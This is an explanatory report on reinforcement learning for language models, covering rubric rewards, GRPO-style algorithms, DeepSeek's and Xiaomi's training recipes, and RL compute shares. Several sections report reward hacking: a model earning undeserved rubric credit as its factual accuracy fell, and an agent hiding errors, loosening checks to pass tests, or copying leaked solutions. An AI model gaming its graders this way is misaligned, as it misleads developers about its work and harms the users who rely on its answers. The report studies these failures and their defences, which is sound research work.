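*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models that played no part in training checked the grades. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit were rejected by all three checkers.

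| Grader in training | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the model was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. The grader accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, for example, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. A better grader therefore makes a longer run worthwhile, much as larger reward models did for Gao and colleagues. But Mahmoud and colleagues note that the strong grader costs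 much more to run, which is partly why weak ones remain common.

Even the strong grader could not make up for a poor rubric. The three frontier models favoured the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the starting model's on 78% when they compared answers without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% depended on whether a claim was true or on leaving something out. It is easy to list what a good answer should contain but very hard to list every way it could be misleading or long-winded, so the model learned to put more in.

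The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure why rubrics worked for research plans and failed here, but Goel and colleagues took precautions against this failure. They penalised any plan longer than 750 words, and they refused credit for a criterion if the relevant part of the plan broke a general guideline, such as the one against overlooked flaws. The experts' complaints about feasibility suggest that these precautions only partly worked. People made the final comparison in Goel and colleagues' study, which makes its evidence stronger in that respect. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on models throughout and ran each configuration only once.

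*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that models exploit rubric rewards in practice, based on scores from a stronger judge that isn't used in training. It proposes dropping criteria from the rubric during training, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template to satisfy them all. This may reduce the use of templates, but it can't add criteria that the rubric's writers missed. Missing criteria probably make essays harder to score with a rubric than medical advice. For example, many dull essays would satisfy a rubric that requires a thesis and three supporting examples.

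### Who judges the strongest model?

Both studies detected the problem with graders stronger than the model in training. A developer training the strongest model in the world has no such grader. (Models exploit rewards computed by programs as well, but a program that checks a proof does not have to be cleverer than whoever wrote it.)

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without it. The gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' rubric scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap tracks success on the rubric, and the medical answers got worse while their rubric scores improved.

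Goel and colleagues say a developer at the frontier would need human experts for evaluation. In their study, experts spent 225 hours comparing two versions of one model. Using experts to provide the reward during training would take far longer. The training method produces eight plans for each goal, so one pass through the 6,872 goals yields about 55,000 plans. At two plans every 45 minutes, reading them would take more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

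## How does reinforcement learning with checkable answers work?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases a model's reward on checks that a program can run. For a mathematics problem, the program finds the model's final answer and compares it with the known solution. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against tests. Only the result affects the reward, so the model can write any reasoning before its answer. A program can compare a number with the right answer in a fraction of a second, while an expert needs 45 minutes to compare two research plans.

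### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Many developers use some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a simpler form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO needs a second network, the value model, to predict at each point in an answer how much reward is still to come, and it uses this prediction as the baseline. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to make predictions from partial answers when the reward arrives only at the end.

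GRPO replaces the value model with an average. For each problem:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, often 16.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the group.
4. Training makes every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in attempts with a negative one.

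The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the two correct attempts add up to +3.46, and those of the six wrong ones add up to −3.46.

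All the tokens in an attempt share one multiplier, as in the simplest policy gradient, so every token in a wrong attempt gets −0.58 even if the only mistake was in the last line.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large multiplier, but it doesn't seem to matter much. Khatri and colleagues got similar results whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

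In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards in that experiment came from a reward model. DeepSeek later combined GRPO with exact checks, and the gains were far larger.

### Problems of the right difficulty

If the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, because every attempt equals the average and every advantage is 0. With groups of 16, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails every attempt in about 85% of groups, and a model that solves it 99% of the time succeeds at every attempt in the same share of groups. At a success rate of 50%, almost every group contains both right and wrong answers.

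DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards the uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) states the rule as a constraint that each group must contain at least one right answer and at least one wrong one. This keeps useless groups out of the update but doesn't recover the compute already used on them. *ProRL Agent* (2026) points out that the waste is worse for agents, whose attempts are long and use a lot of compute.

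Choosing suitable problems in advance takes less compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly a million that were difficult but not impossible for its model, Beam. Some tasks looked too hard because of problems with their setup, such as a website the model couldn't reach or an overly strict memory limit. The right difficulty also changes as the model improves, and Reflection added a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through the training run.

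### Learning from slightly old attempts

Developers usually want more than one update from each round of attempts, but the attempts become outdated as the model changes. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time, which the researchers split into 16 batches, making one update with each. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model wrote the answers.

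Importance weights correct for changes in the model since it wrote an answer. A token's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. If training has raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.15, the token counts 1.5 times as much, because the current model would write it there 1.5 times as often. If the probability has fallen to 0.05, the token counts half as much.

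Clipping limits how far training can go with old attempts. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token in a correct attempt stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it, and a token in a wrong attempt stops once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. This makes it harder for one lucky group to change the model drastically. The best limits have to be found by experiment. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues let a token become 11 times as likely before clipping it. They found that low limits excluded too many tokens from training, while very high limits could make training unstable.

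DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and keeps the lower one unchanged. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can reach 0.6 before clipping stops the increase, but one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. A higher limit lets the rare token's probability increase more, which is useful because that token may begin a better approach. *AgentMath* (2025) adopts the change for this reason.

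*AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* also drop the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, to encourage exploration. Removing the penalty is less risky than in RLHF, because comparing an answer with the correct one works equally well on any text.

Two later variants, GSPO and CISPO, change how the weights work:

| Algorithm | Importance weight | What happens when clipping applies |
|---|---|---|
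| GRPO | One per token | The token drops out of the update |
| DAPO | One per token | The same, but with a higher upper limit |
| GSPO | One per answer | The whole answer drops out |
| CISPO | One per token | The token stays in, with its weight capped |

If a token in a correct answer has become three times as likely and the upper limit is 2, DAPO leaves it out of the update, while CISPO includes it with a weight of 2. When Khatri and colleagues compared the three newer algorithms on mathematics problems, GSPO and CISPO both did substantially better than DAPO, and CISPO finished slightly ahead of GSPO.

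### Why attempts and updates run on separate machines

A model writes an attempt one token at a time, but an update can process a finished attempt all at once, so the two jobs suit different software. Attempts also vary in how long they take. In Beam's training, which included long agent tasks, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, roughly 2% took more than an hour, and about one update in five used an attempt that took more than six hours. If the same machines took turns at writing and updating, most of them would spend much of their time waiting for the slowest attempt. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large model, describes severe idle time when developers train agents this way.

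Developers therefore give each job its own GPUs and run them at the same time. One group keeps writing attempts while the other updates the weights and sends over new copies. The weights can change in the middle of an attempt, so one version of the model may write the beginning and another the end. Beam's tokens were on average five versions old when training used them. The attempts are somewhat stale, but the GPUs do more work. *MOLT* (2026) reports that its training system ran 2.4 times as fast this way as when the two jobs took turns.

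Because the writing and updating machines run separate software, rounding can lead them to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical network weights. This distorts the importance weights. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the network's last layer more precisely on both sets of machines, the estimated pass rate that their training was approaching rose from 52% to 61%.

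### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The company attributed the improvement to large-scale RL on the chain of thought, and reported that accuracy rose with more RL and with more time on each problem.

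The result was impressive but hard to interpret. OpenAI was comparing two different models, and its announcement didn't explain the algorithm, the rewards or the problems used for training. It also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. So outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from RL, or whether the model had first needed many examples of good reasoning to imitate.

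DeepSeek provided a much clearer experiment in January 2025. Guo and colleagues started R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether. The prompt asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, without any advice on how to reason. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

- **Accuracy:** whether the final answer matched the known solution, or whether the code passed its tests.
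- **Format:** whether the model put its reasoning between the right markers.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a reward model because its researchers had seen models exploit reward models in long runs. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and training lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. This training used a few per cent of the compute that pre-training had taken, and it raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem.

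This is better evidence for RL than OpenAI's comparison because the same model was tested before and after. But it doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without examples of reasoning. R1-Zero was given no worked examples after pre-training, but its pre-training data included many. Guo and colleagues note that the data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

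R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, and at one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. Presumably attempts that included checking were right more often, so training made checking more likely. After 8,200 updates, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and accuracy both jumped.

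The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. This is to be expected, because a correct answer earned the same reward whether or not anyone could follow the reasoning.

For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers put back much of what they had removed. They began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then ran RL with an added reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which slightly reduced the model's accuracy. Next, they fine-tuned the model again and ran more RL, with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

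| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 43.2% | 49.2% |

The additional stages made R1 far better at following instructions and writing answers people want to read. They barely improved its performance in competition mathematics, where RL with a simple check had already produced nearly all of the gains.

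Guo and colleagues concluded that the way to unlock a base model's potential was to provide hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute for RL, rather than large-scale human annotation. LeCun had called RL the cherry on the cake in 2016, but by October 2025 Khatri and colleagues described it as central to training language models.

R1 improved much less at repairing software. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on such tasks because checking each attempt took too long.

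### Agents that use tools

Repairing software takes a series of actions rather than a single answer. An agent may search a repository, open some files, edit one, run the tests and edit again. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a cycle in which the model writes tokens that represent an action, the environment carries out the action and returns an observation, and the model uses the observation to choose its next action. At the end, a program checks the result, often with tests that the agent hasn't seen.

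GRPO needs few changes to work here. It treats the whole sequence of actions as one attempt and calculates its advantage by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. Training adjusts the probabilities only of tokens that the model wrote. It excludes the tools' output, such as error messages, because the model isn't being trained to produce it.

Working out which actions deserve the credit becomes much harder. Take the earlier group of eight attempts, in which each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Suppose the agent ran the existing tests before editing in both successes and three of the failures. The pushes on that habit add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73, so training rightly encourages it. If the agent needlessly reread a file in one success and three failures, the pushes cancel, so training rightly doesn't encourage rereading.

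But suppose the agent also deleted a useful error message in one success and one failure. The pushes add up to about +1.15, so training encourages a bad habit because it happened to occur in a successful attempt. Such accidents should average out over many groups. But a long attempt contains many more actions that can be credited or blamed by accident, and its cost limits how many groups a developer can run. Two long attempts also rarely contain exactly the same situation, which makes comparing them less informative.

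One remedy is to score each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* tested this on mathematics, using a reward model to score the steps and calculating each token's advantage from the scores of the steps that followed. Scoring each step gives the policy more specific feedback, but it also brings back a reward model that the policy can exploit, which is why Guo and colleagues avoided the approach for R1-Zero.

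Unfinished attempts are another difficulty, because an agent gets no penalty for never finishing if training ignores them. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training for software agents, the developers of the SWE-Master agent reported that training collapsed when they ignored attempts cut off at the limit. Training was stable when they forced the agent to submit its work and adjusted the reward based on how the attempt ended.

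Generating attempts is also a larger part of the work when a model is trained as an agent. In an experiment with a small model on software repairs, *PEARL* (2026) found that generating attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even though it used four times as many GPUs as updating the model did.

### Xiaomi's recipe

In September 2026, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published *MiMo-V2.6*, an unusually detailed account of training an agent. The larger of its two models, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. The smaller, Flash, has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. Before RL, Xiaomi trained both models further on data that included examples of agents at work, then put them through a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. About two thirds of the RL tasks involved coding, and the rest included general tool use, visual design and cybersecurity.

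For each update, Xiaomi's model writes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. An average attempt is between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, and all of its tokens get their main feedback from one result. Xiaomi drops a task's attempts if all 16 pass or all 16 fail. Attempts that are still running when a batch is full continue after the update, and they may be up to four updates behind the current model.

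For most coding tasks, each attempt first gets a reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether it passes the tests. A second model then examines all the attempts in the group together. If it confirms that an attempt copied a leaked solution, the reward becomes 0. It also ranks the attempts that passed, based on qualities such as precise changes, no unintended effects and code that fits the rest of the project.

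The ranking moves credit from worse passing solutions to better ones. Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so with two passes in eight attempts, each pass starts with an advantage of 0.75. Suppose the grader gives the better pass a quality factor of 1 and the other a factor of 0.5. Multiplying by these factors gives 0.75 and 0.375, and scaling both up to restore the original total gives 1.0 and 0.5. Each failure keeps its advantage of −0.25. Training then applies each attempt's advantage to its tokens, as in ordinary GRPO.

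Training can also correct individual mistakes within an attempt. If the agent writes a faulty tool call, such as one with an invalid tool name, a program can identify the exact tokens. Training ignores those tokens when the attempt succeeds and penalises them more than the others when it fails, so the agent isn't rewarded for a faulty call that it later recovered from. This works only for mistakes that a simple rule can find, so it wouldn't catch the deleted error message.

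To keep training stable, Xiaomi clips importance weights below 0.2 or above 5, and adjusts these limits during the run if the model's choices become too uniform or too random. Xiaomi also reduces the reward for successful attempts that are much longer than other successes on the same task, but only on tasks the model solves often enough, which leaves it free to take longer on harder ones.

Xiaomi tested the group grader by training Flash on coding tasks with and without it. Without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. The agent also increasingly wrote code that hid errors or loosened checks to pass the tests. With the grader, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, and the agent tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

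The RL stage cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, 43.8% of the cost went to writing the attempts, 43.5% to updating the weights and 12.7% to grading. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, Pro improved from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7. After RL, Flash, the smaller model, scored 7.3 points higher than Pro had before RL. But both models had already reached most of their final scores through pre-training and imitation.

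These are Xiaomi's own measurements, but one of its tests makes it less likely that the agent had merely got used to its training set-up. Xiaomi trained a model with four versions of the software that connects the model to its tools, then tested it with three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The model's average score with the unfamiliar software rose from about 50% to 66%.

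## How much of the compute for training now goes to reinforcement learning?

The $2.6 million cost of RL for Xiaomi's larger model is about 13 times what R1-Zero's RL would have cost at $2 per GPU-hour. Developers clearly spend more on RL than they used to, but they also spend more on all training, so RL's share is much harder to determine. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI developers' use of computing power, noted in 2025 that public information about RL compute was sparse. The available figures range from a fraction of a per cent of pre-training to several times as much, and much of that range comes from differences in what developers chose to count.

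### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has published the most useful series of figures. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the whole training of V3, whose base model became R1-Zero. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them, extending the model's context took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, about 0.2% as much as pre-training. The post-training figure includes supervised fine-tuning, so RL took even less. It excludes the compute used for the R1-series models whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate.

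Dividing R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours of RL by V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training gives the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues cite. In late 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a figure of more than 10% of pre-training cost for a newer model. If DeepSeek was comparing with V3's original run, that means at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or about 2.7 times R1-Zero's. The paper calls this budget "post-training" in one place and "RL training" in another.

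OpenAI has disclosed growth in its RL compute, but not the share of training compute that goes to RL. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise in RL compute from o1 to o3, but the amount used for o1 is unknown, so the rise doesn't tell us how much o3 used. The evidence for the rise is a chart that OpenAI showed when it announced o3, and according to Epoch AI the presenters never said what its compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it was RL compute, because the chart shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little total training compute could hardly have scored that high.

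Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made the boldest early claim when it announced a new model in *Grok 4* (July 2025). It wrote that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but gave no figures for the compute used. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, Grok 4's RL took ten times as much compute as Grok 3's. Together, these claims would put Grok 3's RL at around a tenth of pre-training compute.

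Other claims from the launch are less believable. R&D World reports that Musk described another tenfold rise in training from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If pre-training compute stayed the same and RL compute rose from a tenth of that amount to an equal amount, the total would have less than doubled, so the tenfold figure makes sense only for RL. A co-founder also said that xAI had used ten times more RL compute than any rival, but xAI was in no position to know how much its rivals had used.

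Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers, went further. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), it reported that it had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pre-trained model it used for Composer 1, and that post-training had taken more compute than pre-training had. In May, *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a successor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says on its product page that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor added about 5.7 times as much compute as the base model had taken.

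Outsiders have made estimates for some other models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro used under 5% as much compute as pre-training, and that the figure for the Chinese developer Qwen was around 5%. Kourabi and Patel, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, don't show how they arrived at either number.

| Stated in | Model | Compared with pre-training | What was counted | Source |
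|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | All post-training, in GPU-hours | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | RL, in estimated FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" | RL, no unit given | xAI |
| Oct 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | RL, in GPU-hours | Khatri and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | RL or all post-training, as cost | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
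| Jan 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | All post-training, analysts' estimate | Kourabi and Patel |
| Jan 2026 | Qwen models | About 5% | All post-training, analysts' estimate | Kourabi and Patel |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | All post-training, no unit given | Cursor |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Continued pre-training and RL | Cursor |

### GPU-hours and FLOP give different answers

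A GPU rarely performs as many floating-point operations as it could, and it performs fewer in an hour of RL than in an hour of pre-training. In RL, the model writes rollouts one token at a time, and while it does, the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

To estimate training costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a GPU's peak speed. For RL, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which shows how uncertain the number is. If a developer splits its GPU-hours equally between the two, with pre-training at 25% of peak speed and RL at 5%, RL accounts for only a sixth of the FLOP.

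R1-Zero's published settings allow a rough check. Its 5.3 million attempts, at an average of 10,000 tokens (probably on the high side), come to 53 billion tokens. For each parameter in use, writing a token takes about 2 FLOP and learning from it about 6. Pre-training also takes about 6 per token, and V3 read 14.8 trillion tokens. So

RL FLOP / pre-training FLOP ≈ (8 × 53 billion) / (6 × 14.8 trillion) ≈ 0.5%

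The same RL run used 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, but only about 0.5% as many FLOP. Both figures are correct, but GPU-hours are the better guide to what a developer gave up to do the RL, since it could have used those hours for something else.

Epoch AI's own estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was far higher, at about 20% of pre-training. Epoch assumed that RL required about 2 trillion tokens, but R1-Zero could have generated at most about 210 billion, even if every attempt had reached the length limit. The estimate was for R1 rather than R1-Zero, but 20% is much too high unless R1's RL was many times larger than R1-Zero's.

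These differences greatly change guesses about OpenAI's models. Epoch AI used R1 as a stand-in for o1, which had similar scores. If o1's RL used 20% as much compute as its pre-training, and o3's RL used ten times as much as o1's, then o3's RL used twice as much compute as pre-training. If the figure for o1 was 3.75%, o3's RL used a little over a third as much as pre-training, and if it was 0.5%, a twentieth.

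### What counts as RL?

"Post-training" covers more than RL, and developers keep combining methods in new ways. Cursor's 85% includes continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished base model on more text, still by predicting the next token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor combined continued pre-training with RL for the previous model too. It is unclear how much of the 85% was RL.

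*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a harder case. DeepSeek trained more than ten separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL with GRPO. For V3.2, it had then trained the combined model with a further stage of RL on all kinds of task, but for V4 it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

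This stage needs rollouts, as RL does, so it takes the same kind of computing, but it uses no reward. The specialists learned from reward and the final model learned by copying them, so V4's abilities depend on RL that its final stage doesn't contain. V4 would appear to have almost no RL if DeepSeek counted only the final model's training, but RL would be central if it also counted the specialists' training.

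The comparison also depends on the size of the base model. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Ultra's RL took 140,000 GPU-hours, more than R1-Zero's, but that was still under 1% of pre-training. At the other extreme, Cursor started with a model that Moonshot had already pre-trained, so it put its own compute into later training.

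Some models need little RL because they learn from the outputs of models already trained with it. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Before the RL stage, Microsoft had trained it to imitate reasoning written by o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained with RL.

### Most compute goes to neither

All these percentages describe the training of a released model, which is a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The figures were 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published accounts before listing on the stock exchange. The rest of the spending went to uses such as experiments, synthetic data and models that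 the companies never released.

If RL made up half of the compute for OpenAI's final runs, that RL would have used about 5% of the company's research compute. RL in experiments could have used far more compute than that or far less. RL may need many experiments, since developers have to find out which problems, rewards and settings work, and Epoch AI warned that this overhead could keep RL from scaling as far as people expect. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, before most of the growth in RL.

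### Epoch's forecast

OpenAI apparently increased RL compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that if developers kept multiplying it by ten every few months, RL would catch up with the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

Suppose RL starts at 1% of the compute in the largest runs and grows tenfold every four months, while those runs grow fourfold a year, or about 1.6-fold every four months. RL would need 6% of their compute after four months, 40% after eight and 250% after twelve. Around the tenth month, it would need all the compute a developer can afford for a single model, and the fast growth would have to stop. Starting at 0.1% would delay this by only five months.

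RL still had plenty of room to grow in early 2025. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on RL. He said that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to increase it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

The forecast has since fit some developers but not others. xAI claimed that its RL had reached pre-training scale in July 2025. Cursor increased its RL compute twentyfold in a few months, and by February 2026 it had used more compute for RL than had gone into its base model, though that model probably took much less compute than the largest training runs. DeepSeek's share rose much more slowly, from 3.75% to above 10% over most of a year, whereas a tenfold rise every four months would have taken it past 100%. According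 to Kourabi and Patel, Google increased post-training for Gemini 3 but still did little of it compared with its rivals.

Nobody outside the companies can yet check whether growth then slowed to fourfold a year. Checking would require two comparable figures from a developer that had already reached the limit. Cursor's two figures aren't comparable because they involve different kinds of training and perhaps different base models.

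Epoch's forecast also implies a limit on how much RL's share of training compute can grow. Once RL uses half of a developer's training compute, its share can at most double, however useful RL is. How best to divide compute between RL and other training is a separate question.

### Pre-training is still growing too

DeepSeek offers the clearest evidence that pre-training still brings gains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's reasoning scores to more RL, but says the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had less total training compute. DeepSeek said it would fix this with more pre-training, and then trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, against 14.8 trillion for V3. V4-Pro also uses 49 billion parameters for each token, up from 37 billion, so its pre-training took about three times as many FLOP as V3's.

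DeepSeek tested the base models before any post-training, so RL can't have caused the differences below directly:

| Test of base model | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

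V4-Pro roughly doubled V3.2's scores on factual questions, but it improved only a little in mathematics and did worse on one of the programming tests. Besides using more compute, DeepSeek improved its data and network design. V4-Flash, a smaller model, took fewer FLOP to pre-train than V3 but still beat V3.2 on most tests.

The difference between V4-Flash and V4-Pro in contest mathematics largely disappears after post-training, even though Pro took nearly four times as much pre-training compute. With the most time to think, Pro scores 95.2% and Flash 94.8% on a 2026 mathematics contest, where there is little room left to improve. More pre-training still helps with facts and with long practical tasks. Pro scores 57.9% and Flash 34.1% on SimpleQA Verified, and Pro scores 67.9% and Flash 56.9% on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working at a command line.

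The evidence about the large American developers is second-hand. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling up pre-training. This concession is a little more convincing because they had been arguing since June 2025 that RL was the critical path to further progress.

Their main example on the other side is OpenAI, which they believe used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. If so, OpenAI got a better model with less compute by putting a larger share of it into post-training.

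But Kourabi and Patel add that OpenAI had been having problems with pre-training and has since fixed them. Those problems may be part of why it relied on RL. The GPT-5 estimate is also relevant to the forecast. If all of GPT-5's training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, then so did its RL, which means that in August 2025 OpenAI's RL had not yet caught up with its largest training run.

Cursor, which has the highest published share of compute used after pre-training, also evidently thinks a better base model is worth training. Instead of continuing to add RL to Kimi K2.5, it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

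### A vendor's view of effort

RL's share of developers' effort may be growing faster than its share of compute. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers. Chetan Rane, who runs its RL environment business, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of Scale's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

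Rane sells RL environments, so he has an interest in saying that demand for them is high. His figure also covers only the work that developers send to Scale. Developers don't need Scale's contractors to collect trillions of tokens from the web, so the figure excludes most pre-training. RL has probably displaced other work done by hand, such as writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning.

According to Kourabi and Patel, several AI developers mostly stopped using Scale after its deal with Meta, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were buying. Some of the shift towards RL may therefore reflect which customers stayed.

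## How does performance grow as more compute is spent on reinforcement learning?

In pre-training, developers can estimate in advance how much a model will improve with more compute. They train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of run they are considering. Researchers have only recently tried the same with RL on language models, and the curve they fit has a different shape.

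### A power law and an S-curve

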